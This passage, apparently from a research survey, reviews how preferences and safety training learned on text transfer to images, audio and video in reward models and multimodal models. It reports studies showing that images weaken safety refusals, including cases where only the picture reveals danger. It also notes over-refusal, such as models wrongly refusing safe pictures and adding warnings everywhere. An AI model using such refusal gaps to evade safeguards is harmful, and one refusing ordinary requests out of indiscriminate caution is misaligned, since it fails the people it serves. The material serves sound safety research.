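On Multimodal RewardBench, reward models trained on text datasets did at least as well overall as those trained on image datasets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of safety and mathematics in the text data. On hallucination, however, the text-trained models trailed by more than 30 points. If the wrong answers in the image datasets and the benchmark were generated in similar ways, familiar wording may account for part of the image-trained models' lead.

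Transfer in the other direction was weak. Adding image pairs to the text pairs did not improve the model's judgement of text answers, and text-only language models trained on the same text pairs did better. The researchers recommend a separate reward model for text.

### Merging a text reward model into a vision-language model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more directly, without further training. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, they combined Llama-3.2-11B-Vision with Tulu-2.5-RM, a text reward model. Both descend from the text model Llama-3.1-8B, so their shared layers have matching weights. The merged model takes its image encoder and connector from the vision model and its scoring layer from the reward model.

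For the layers in between, one of the methods adds up what each model learned after the split. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ_V for the vision model's and θ_R for the reward model's, then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_V - \theta_0) + \lambda(\theta_R - \theta_0)$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.56 in the vision model and 0.47 in the reward model. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. A variant called DARE first drops a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest, which reduces interference between the two models.

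The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, prompted to compare answers | 42.9 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM, text only | 38.9 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM with the vision model's description of the image | 43.8 |
| Simple average of the weights | 51.0 |
| Best merge (DARE with added changes) | 59.7 |
| Best merge without the image | 44.5 |

The merged model beat both of its sources, but only when it had the image, so merging had combined judgement learned from text with the ability to process images. Giving the text model a description of the image did not achieve this. The result is still modest, since both sources scored below the 50% expected from guessing and the best merge reached only 49.2% on the benchmark's general questions. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, the merged model chose the correct answer slightly more often without the image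 (32.1%) than with it (30.3%), perhaps because the task depends mostly on reasoning.

The researchers chose settings such as λ using 400 pairs from RLAIF-V, so the method also used some preferences about images. They tested only one family of models and did not use the merged model as a reward model in training.

### From text to captions to images

*RoVRM* (2024) trained a reward model based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, first on text preferences, then on preference pairs with captions in place of images, and finally on pairs with images. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train generative reward models in the same order.

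MSRL first teaches InternVL3.5 to write out its judgements, using 40,000 text examples. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs, keeping the image encoder and connector frozen. The next stage uses 20,000 multimodal pairs in which GPT-5's captions replace the images and videos. This stage also adds a small reward for recognizing the type of task and reuses some of the earlier text pairs so that the model does not forget them.

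Before the last stage, the model learns to judge from the image as it had judged from the caption. It writes several judgements based on the caption, a majority vote picks the verdict, and the most confident judgement with that verdict becomes a training example. Given only the image, the model must reproduce the caption and the judgement. The last stage is reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs with the actual images and videos.

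The baselines use the same backbone and multimodal pairs, without the text stage. The table gives accuracy in percent on VL-RewardBench for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-output baseline | 54.8 | 75.6 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| Generative baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| Full MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
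| MSRL without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| MSRL without caption pairs | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| MSRL without learning from its own judgements | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| MSRL without the final image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Text preferences made the largest difference, about seven points. The gain was greatest on general questions and small on hallucination, which fits the results for BaseReward. In the 4-billion-parameter version, however, the score rose from 65.4% to 80.5% on hallucination and only from 56.6% to 62.4% on general questions. The benefit may therefore depend on what the backbone lacks.

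MSRL also raised accuracy from 80.6% to 85.5% on answers about video and from 76.2% to 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, where a prompted Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.1%. The version without the final stage still outperformed both baselines, but it had learned from labelled multimodal pairs through their captions, so its score does not measure transfer from text alone.

### Nine tasks with stated criteria

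Most reward benchmarks cover text and images and do not specify what makes an answer better. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 pairs of answers, each with a stated criterion for comparing them. The same pair can have different labels under different criteria, such as detail and brevity. Three annotators labelled each pair and could choose a tie.

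The researchers also trained MiniCPM-o-2.6, an omni-modal model, on different parts of their data as a reward model that outputs a score. The full mix contains 317,000 pairs about text, images and video generation, but none about audio or 3D. The first column of results shows the average for the existing judges, only six of which could handle audio. All figures are percentages, with ties included as a third option.

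| Task | Existing judges | MiniCPM-o, untrained | Text pairs only | Pairs about images only | Full mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a text question | 67.3 | 61.4 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Answer about an image | 55.5 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| Answer about a video | 63.0 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| Answer about audio | 59.7 | 60.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| Generate an image | 55.3 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 41.5 | 58.4 |
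| Generate a video | 55.6 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 48.8 | 64.1 |
| Generate audio | 34.8 | 21.9 | 56.0 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Generate a 3D object | 54.0 | 37.1 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 67.9 |
| Edit an image | 48.6 | 39.3 | 54.2 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| Average | 56.7 | 46.7 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 65.4 |

Existing judges did worst on generated audio, where they were right only 52.6% of the time even with ties excluded, barely better than guessing. They did second worst on image editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing judge overall, scored 66.5% but could not be tested on the audio tasks. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

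Training on text pairs alone made the reward model better at judging answers about images, video and audio, but slightly worse at judging generated images. Training on pairs about generated images and videos raised accuracy on those tasks and on 3D objects, but lowered it to 52.3% on text questions. The full mix was best or nearly best on every task. Leaving out the pairs with stated criteria reduced its average to 58.7%.

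The improvement on audio is smaller than it looks because, for score-output models, the researchers chose the tie threshold that gave the highest accuracy. The untrained model did not have this advantage. Without ties, the full mix still raised accuracy from 69.8% to 75.5% on answers about audio and from 54.8% to 66.4% on generated audio, even though the training pairs included no audio.

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticizes the benchmark because its answers about video average only 133 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models produce. Each judge also sees the answers in only one order, so a bias toward the first answer can distort the result.

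Uneven judgement across modalities carries over into training. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a judge scored a model's descriptions of pictures and of sounds, with equal weight on each score. The judge awarded the visual score about three times as often as the sound score. Training with this reward made the model's answers depend more on the image but did not change how much they depended on sound.

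### When text preferences help and when they mislead

Text preferences and text-only shortcuts both rely on the wording of an answer. Broad text data from many sources can teach a judge to recognize faulty calculations or dangerous advice, which are bad whatever the picture shows. A narrow set of image pairs made by a single method encourages the judge to learn shortcuts, such as treating an unrequested detail as a sign of the wrong answer, which works only in datasets whose errors happen to take that form.

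Benchmarks can overstate the transfer. If many of the pairs can be judged from the wording alone, a judge trained on text will score well on them without getting better at using images. The merging experiment is stronger evidence on this point, because Li, Lin and colleagues also tested their model without the image and its advantage disappeared. MSRL's ablations remove stages of training but keep the images in the test, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on the images.

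Text preferences are therefore most useful where the better answer depends on reasoning, safety or following instructions. Where both answers read well and only the image shows which is true, the judge also needs image pairs whose labels cannot be guessed. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the effect of adding such pairs, built from altered photographs, when training a judge of generated images. The extra pairs left accuracy on familiar data at 66.3% but raised accuracy on tests of visual understanding from 78.4% to 85.3%.

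For answers about images, developers could pair the same two answers with two different pictures, as SymMPO does, so that wording alone cannot predict the labels. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) supports this principle for rewards that a program checks. On ordinary visual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without images gained nearly four fifths as much as one trained with them. When the question stayed the same across scenes and only the image determined the answer, training without images brought almost no gain.

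## Whether alignment learned in one modality holds in another

A model trained on typed conversations to refuse dangerous requests may still comply with the same requests in a photograph or voice message. Some transfer is plausible because the modalities share a backbone. Developers would welcome it because preference data for text are cheaper to collect and more consistently labelled than data for other modalities.

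Most of the direct tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests or warns the user, so they are only indirect evidence about helpfulness and social bias. Refusals are probably among the easier behaviours to transfer, because a refusal can use nearly the same words for every harmful request, whereas a helpful answer has to differ from one photograph to the next.

### How to measure transfer

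Cross-modal transfer is the extent to which behaviour trained on inputs of one modality appears on inputs of another. A simple measure compares the gains in the two modalities:

$$T = \frac{\text{gain on the target modality}}{\text{gain on the trained modality}}$$

Suppose developers use only text to train a model to warn people about dangerous mixtures of household chemicals, and the share of safe answers rises from 60% to 90% for typed questions and from 40% to 55% for questions with photographs. The gains are 30 and 15 points, so T, the second gain divided by the first, is 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that nothing carried over, and a negative value would mean that the training made answers about photographs worse.

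This ratio can mislead when the two modalities start from different levels. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, trained the omni-modal model MiniCPM-o 2.6 on text preferences about harmful requests. Its safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.75 to 0.87 for text and from 0.29 to 0.47 for text with an image. T is then 0.18/0.12 = 1.5, as if training on text had worked better for images than for text. But the text score could rise by at most 0.25, while the other could rise by 0.71. Pan and colleagues therefore report the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

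$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

This gives 48% for text and 25% for text with an image, so the transfer (the second divided by the first) is about 0.53.

It also helps to compare the gain from transfer with the gain from training on the target modality itself. If training with photographs would have raised the invented model's score on photographs by 20 points, the 15 points from text-only training are 75% of that gain. Both trained models are scored on the same test, so different starting levels cannot distort the result.

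Neither calculation works on a finished model whose training data are unknown. If the model refuses typed requests more often than photographed ones, its safety training on text may have transferred poorly to photographs, or its developers may have trained it on both kinds of input and had less success with photographs.

Transfer also depends on what the new modality contributes. A user can type "Can I mix bleach with ammonia?", say it aloud or photograph it on a handwritten note. The content is the same each time, and the model only has to recognize it in another form. But if the user photographs a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia and types "Can I mix these?", the words are harmless and only the photograph shows the danger. The model then has to identify both liquids, connect them with the question and infer that the mixture is toxic.

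### The same request in another form

Pan and colleagues built their benchmark from 972 harmful requests, each converted into 24 forms. These include pictures or videos of the request's key words, generated scenes, synthetic speech, and combinations of these. Before scoring an answer, they check that the model can describe the input, so that a model does not count as safe just because it misunderstood the request.

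They trained separate copies of MiniCPM-o 2.6 on four existing safety datasets, using supervised fine-tuning for VLGuard and DPO for the others. The table shows the percentage of the possible improvement that each copy achieved. In these tests, the images show written words and the audio is synthetic speech.

| Training data | Inputs in training | Text | Text and image | Text and audio | Text, image and audio |
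|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Harmless | text | 48.0 | 25.4 | 36.7 | 26.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | text | 28.0 | 12.7 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| VLGuard | text and images | 48.0 | 69.0 | 56.7 | 51.4 |
| SPA-VL | text and images | 48.0 | 60.6 | 51.7 | 54.2 |

Each dataset worked best on the kind of input it contained, which Pan and colleagues call a "diagonal effect". But the effect is not symmetrical. The datasets with images improved answers to plain text as much as the better text dataset did, and they also did better on audio, which none of the four datasets contained. One likely reason is that every example with an image also contains a written question, so these datasets also train the model on text.

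The datasets differ in their requests and answers as well as in modality. To separate these influences, Pan and colleagues converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four versions each: text, text with images, text with audio, and all three together. They trained a new copy of the model on each version. Copies trained and tested on the same kind of input did only slightly better than copies trained on the original version of the data. The share recovered was lowest when text, image and audio were combined, even though the training inputs matched the test.

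If unfamiliar inputs were the main cause of the diagonal effect, converting the data should have helped much more. Much of VLGuard's advantage on images therefore probably comes from its requests and answers. Developers who convert a text dataset into pictures and speech can expect a modest gain.

The safety score also favours refusals. If a is the share of harmful answers and f the share of refusals, it is

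$$\text{safety score} = \frac{(1-a)(1+0.5f)}{1.5}$$

A model that always explains the danger, without ever refusing or giving a harmful answer, scores only 0.67. On text with an image, training on VLGuard lowered the share of harmful answers from 62% to 14% but raised refusals from 28% to 72%. A general tendency to refuse may be part of what transferred in these experiments.

On the benchmark, all 11 finished models that Pan and colleagues tested scored lower when sound, pictures and text were combined than when each came alone. Gemini 3 Pro's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.75, and the average for VITA-1.5, an open model, fell from 0.90 to 0.52.

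*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), a smaller test with handwritten prompts and human judges, found less of a problem. It pairs short questions with photographs, for example "Should I drink all of this?" with a picture of bleach. Each of the 400 prompts also has a text equivalent that names what the photograph shows. MiniCPM-V 2.6 gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with images and 2.5% of the text equivalents, a difference of about 19 prompts. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of each.

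The unsafe rates understate the difference, because models sometimes avoided harm only by misunderstanding the photograph or asking what the user meant. Röttger and colleagues call such answers "safe by accident". Excluding these answers, MiniCPM-V recognized the danger in 84% of the prompts with images and 95% of the text equivalents, compared with 93% and 98.5% for GPT-4o. The models date from 2024, and the prompts were simple and direct. The results also compare modalities in finished models and don't measure transfer from a known set of training data.

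### When only the image shows the danger

*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the written questions in earlier multimodal safety tests usually gave away what was dangerous in the picture, so a model could refuse correctly without looking at it. Results on these flawed tests had led early research to suggest that multimodal models might not need safety data with images, because training on text worked about as well.

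A safety classifier judged each question with and without its image. In VLSafe, one of the older tests, it rated 91.4% of the questions unsafe with their images, and nearly all of these (91.1% of the total) unsafe from the text alone. The difference was below one percentage point on all four tests examined, and at most five points when GPT-4o was the judge.

The VLSBench benchmark has 2,241 questions with harmless wording and images that make them dangerous. Language models first wrote harmful questions about existing or planned images, then reworded them so that the text no longer revealed the danger. GPT-4o removed questions that still revealed what the image showed or had lost their meaning. An answer counts as safe if the model refuses or warns the user.

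Hu and colleagues compared DPO on the SPA-VL preference pairs with DPO on the same kind of pairs without images. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. It covers only the plain requests for JailbreakV, another older test.

| Training | JailbreakV | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| DPO with images | 98.2 | 99.9 | 27.0 |
| DPO without images | 94.2 | 98.0 | 14.0 |

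Training without images achieved 97% of the gain from training with them on VLSafe, but 36% on VLSBench. With the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, DPO with and without images scored within half a point of each other on both older tests.

Even after DPO with images, LLaVA gave unsafe answers to almost three quarters of the VLSBench questions. The SPA-VL training data may be partly responsible. Li, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, 2025) point out that the dataset's questions have little connection with its images. Such pairs give a model little training in combining the two.

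Models scored lower on VLSBench after supervised fine-tuning on text alone than after fine-tuning with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 14.0% with text data and 21.3% with images, while Qwen2-VL-7B reached 67.4% and 78.4%. The text and image data came from different sources, so the gap does not measure the effect of images alone. Text-only training still raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 13.8%, achieving 83% of the gain from training with images, so the limit on transfer differs greatly between models.

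Some of these gains may come from indiscriminate caution. VLSBench contains only dangerous combinations, so a model that adds a warning to every answer would get a perfect score. Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, the test of knowledge and visual reasoning, fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text-only fine-tuning. It fell to 30.3 after fine-tuning with images, so the version with the best safety result lost much of its usefulness on ordinary questions.

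Replacing the images with captions shows how much of the difficulty comes from vision. On 200 VLSBench questions, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 16.0% safely with the image and 22.5% with a caption. InternVL2.5-8B did worse with captions, falling from 17.0% to 11.5%. The captions may have left out some dangerous details, but the models also seem to have trouble connecting a harmless question with a danger described elsewhere, even when both are in text.

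Newer models still have this weakness. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the danger, but to only 53.3% when the danger was in the image.

### Converting text preferences and rejecting blind answers

Developers can also transfer the preference labels from text to images instead of relying on the model to transfer the behaviour. Li and colleagues started with text conversations in which people had chosen the more harmless of two answers. Software found the people, places and things named in each question and searched for a matching picture. A language model then rewrote the question to remove those names. After strict filtering, 5,667 of about 44,800 examples remained, each with a picture and the original human preference.

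DPO on these data raised LLaVA-1.5's share of safe answers from 61% to 82% on 275 test questions. The researchers also found that the original LLaVA relied too much on wording. Asked how to transport "these items" across a border, it rightly refused when the picture showed drugs but also refused when it showed a suitcase. When the researchers swapped a safe picture into ten such cases, half of the responses were wrong refusals.

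Their remedy, blind preference optimization, adds a second rejected answer to each pair. The model writes this answer, y_b, without seeing the picture. With r for the implied reward in DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_b)\big)$$

NaPO combines human preferences with rejected answers written without the picture. It raised the share of safe answers to 89%, with about 19 more questions answered safely than with DPO. Training on these rejected answers alone left the share at 61%, so they helped only in combination with the human preferences. That makes sense, because an answer written without the picture may be irrelevant without being harmful, in which case rejecting it teaches the model nothing about safety.

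Training with images also affected answers to plain text. On the text-only questions of MM-SafetyBench, another safety test, the unsafe rate was 77.1% before training, 75.6% after DPO and 58.0% after blind preference optimization. These results do not show whether the method fixed the wrong refusals, since refusing more often would also improve the safety scores.

### Why images trigger fewer refusals than text

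Researchers have looked for the cause in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. One explanation is that a picture and a text with the same meaning produce different hidden states, so the layers that detect danger in text do not detect it in pictures.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether alignment learned on text holds for images, using about 20,500 captioned pictures of things such as guns, alcohol and injuries. When asked to describe the harmful content, Qwen-VL-Chat declined for 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the pictures. Its text-only backbone declined for 86.4% of the captions, so the model had kept its refusals for text but not extended them to images. The test is a questionable measure of safety, since describing a picture of a beer harms nobody,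 but it shows that the model treated the same content very differently as text and as images.

To find where refusals begin, Xu and colleagues looked for the layers where words such as "sorry" gain the most probability. At these layers, the hidden states of pictures and their captions were not very similar. Adding the caption's average hidden state to those of the picture made the model refuse more often, especially when done at these layers. This is weaker support than it seems, because the addition also gives the model the caption's content, which might make it refuse even if the picture's own hidden states still didn't match the caption's.

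They then trained a model to bring the hidden states of pictures and captions closer together, without any safety training on images. The model declined to describe 30.8% of the gun pictures, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6 with the same backbone. Text may again have contributed to the refusals, because the method also gives the model a related text for each picture, from a collection that includes 5,000 harmful texts. The researchers report some improvement over LLaVA-1.5 even without the extra text.

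A different mismatch would arise if adding an image disturbed a model's hidden states regardless of what the image showed. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave models the explicitly harmful questions from VLSafe with different images or no image. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
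|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Question and caption | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Question and original image | 61.5 | 31.8 |
| Question and blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 |

A blank image contains nothing to misread, so a failure to recognize its content cannot explain these results. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the disturbance and reverse it while the model answers. If h is the hidden state for the question with its image, h_text the one for the question alone and h_blank the one for the question with a meaningless image, the corrected state is

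$$h^{*} = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

The term in brackets removes the effect of having any image, while h keeps what this particular image shows. A separate correction for each question cut the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the original images from 61.5% to 3.2%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of school science, fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%.

This explanation fits LLaVA-1.5 well but seems less important for newer models. If any image still disabled refusals, Qwen3-VL-8B should fail to refuse even when a request is explicitly harmful. Xiao and colleagues tested pairs of requests with the same unsafe image, where only one request was worded in an openly harmful way. The harmful wording strongly increased the model's tendency to refuse.

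They propose that Qwen3-VL can refuse such requests but that images activate this ability too weakly. They inspected 200 unsafe responses and found that the model had apparently overlooked the danger in 37%. In the other 63%, it had responded to the dangerous object without treating it as a reason for caution. In one case, it identified a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts.

Xiao and colleagues took the average hidden state for openly harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted the average for requests that it wrongly answered. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states made the model more likely to refuse the requests it had previously answered. At most layers, it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions. At a few layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B, the vector affected dangerous requests much more than harmless ones. The researchers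 used these layers as the starting point for a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The evidence from attention is less convincing. Harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to text, while the dangerous parts of images received 3.0% of its attention to images. But an image usually takes up far more tokens than a short question, so even an important region may get a small share.

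If a model uses the same mechanism to refuse text and image requests, damaging it should make the model less safe on both. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were highly active for dangerous images and for dangerous text, but not for harmless inputs. They kept only those found in both English and at least one other language. The table shows the effect of switching off either these neurons or the same number of random ones in Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns give the percentage of unsafe answers across ten languages, and the last gives accuracy on MMMU, the test of university-level questions.

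| Neurons switched off | Danger in the image | Danger in the text | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 19.6 | 50.9 |
| Random neurons | 28.3 | 20.3 | 49.6 |
| Shared neurons | 50.4 | 51.0 | 50.7 |

The shared neurons matter for safety in both modalities and hardly affect general ability. This supports the idea that images and text use some of the same mechanisms, and it is compatible with images triggering those mechanisms only weakly.

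Shi and colleagues then trained only these shared neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, on English safety data. The rate of unsafe answers fell to 10.0% for dangerous images and 6.9% for dangerous text. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered the rates to 19.3% and 12.4%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on choosing the shared ones. The English data also included images, so the experiment is better evidence of transfer between languages than from text to images. A stricter test would be to train the shared neurons on text alone and measure the effect on dangerous images.

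A prompting experiment also suggests that models often fail to use an ability they have. Hu and colleagues found that adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers to 44.5% on a 500-question sample of VLSBench, compared with 27.0% for DPO with images on the full benchmark. The instruction did not improve the model's vision. It may have made the model consider the danger, but it may also have made the model warn about everything, and results on VLSBench cannot rule that out.

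For current models, then, a weak link between recognizing a danger and acting on it explains more of the evidence than a general disruption caused by images. It also fits the results for text-only training, which can strengthen a refusal that the wording already triggers but gives the model no examples of a picture making a harmless question dangerous.

### What carries over to helpful answers

Helpful answers depend on abilities that may be weaker in a new modality. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this for speech. They connected a speech encoder to four text models from the Llama and Qwen families and trained each one twice, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The training data were about 637,000 spoken instructions with written answers. They then gave the eight resulting models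 the same questions in spoken and written form, testing knowledge, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests.

On average, the models performed 25% worse on speech than their original backbones did on text. About 9 points of that drop came from the training, which had made the models worse on text too. The other 16 or so came from receiving the question as speech. Because the training was supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, the study measures how much ability carries over, not how much alignment does. But a model that understands a spoken question less well will probably give a less helpful answer, even if it has learned perfectly from text what people prefer.

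The gap was smaller in models whose hidden states for speech and text were more alike. Their similarity in direction explained 75% of the variation in the gap with LoRA, but only 39% when all the weights changed. Similarity and performance can both improve during training, so the correlation does not prove that greater similarity improves performance. Xiang and colleagues also report that directly adjusting the hidden states for important speech tokens can correct some wrong answers, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a causal link.

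A comparison with older voice assistants, which transcribe speech first, shows how much helpfulness can be lost without a transcript. On VoiceBench, a test of spoken questions, a speech recognizer followed by Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.1, while LLaMA-Omni, which processes speech directly, scored 37.5. A transcript gives the language model the kind of input on which it learned to be helpful.

Adding vision can also make a language model less helpful in text. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier test on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10. The text model Vicuna-13B scored 6.57, and the LLaVA model built on it scored 5.92, below even the smaller Vicuna-7B. Instruction tuning with images had apparently undone some of what Vicuna had learned about conversation. This result comes from one old model, and the Qwen team now mixes plain text into Qwen3-VL's training to prevent such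 losses.

Preference training in one modality can also make a model less helpful in another. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B with safety DPO on text alone, its MM-Vet score fell from 53.8 to 45.3, almost the same as the 45.4 it scored after DPO on text and images. All MM-Vet questions involve images, so the text-only training had lowered the model's performance on questions about images. The same training did not lower LLaVA-1.5-7B's score, which went from 29.8 to 30.2. Developers who use text preferences to save money therefore need to test helpfulness in every modality the model supports.

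### What safety results suggest about social bias

None of these experiments measured whether training against stereotypes in text makes a model fairer to people in photographs or to speakers with different voices. About 12% of the VLSBench questions concern hate, but the benchmark measures whether a model refuses or warns, not whether it treats people equally. The speech studies described earlier found that some stereotypes carry over from the backbone, but a correction to the backbone may not carry over equally well.

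The safety results suggest one way this transfer might fail. Suppose developers train a model on written questions such as "A man and a woman in scrubs are talking. Which one is the doctor?" and reward it for answering that the text doesn't say. The model could learn to rely on the words "man" and "woman" as the cue for this careful answer. If a user then uploads a photograph of the two people and asks "Who is the doctor here?", the question doesn't mention gender. The model may recognize that one person is a man and the other a woman without connecting this to what it learned, much as Qwen3-VL recognized the firearm without responding cautiously.

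Researchers could test transfer directly by training a model on text alone and then presenting the same situations in four forms: text that states the person's gender, a photograph with a caption that states it, a photograph without a caption, and questions spoken in cloned male and female voices. If bias fell only when words stated the gender, the model would have learned to respond to the words. The test would also need cases where the evidence settles the answer, such as a name badge that identifies the woman as the doctor.
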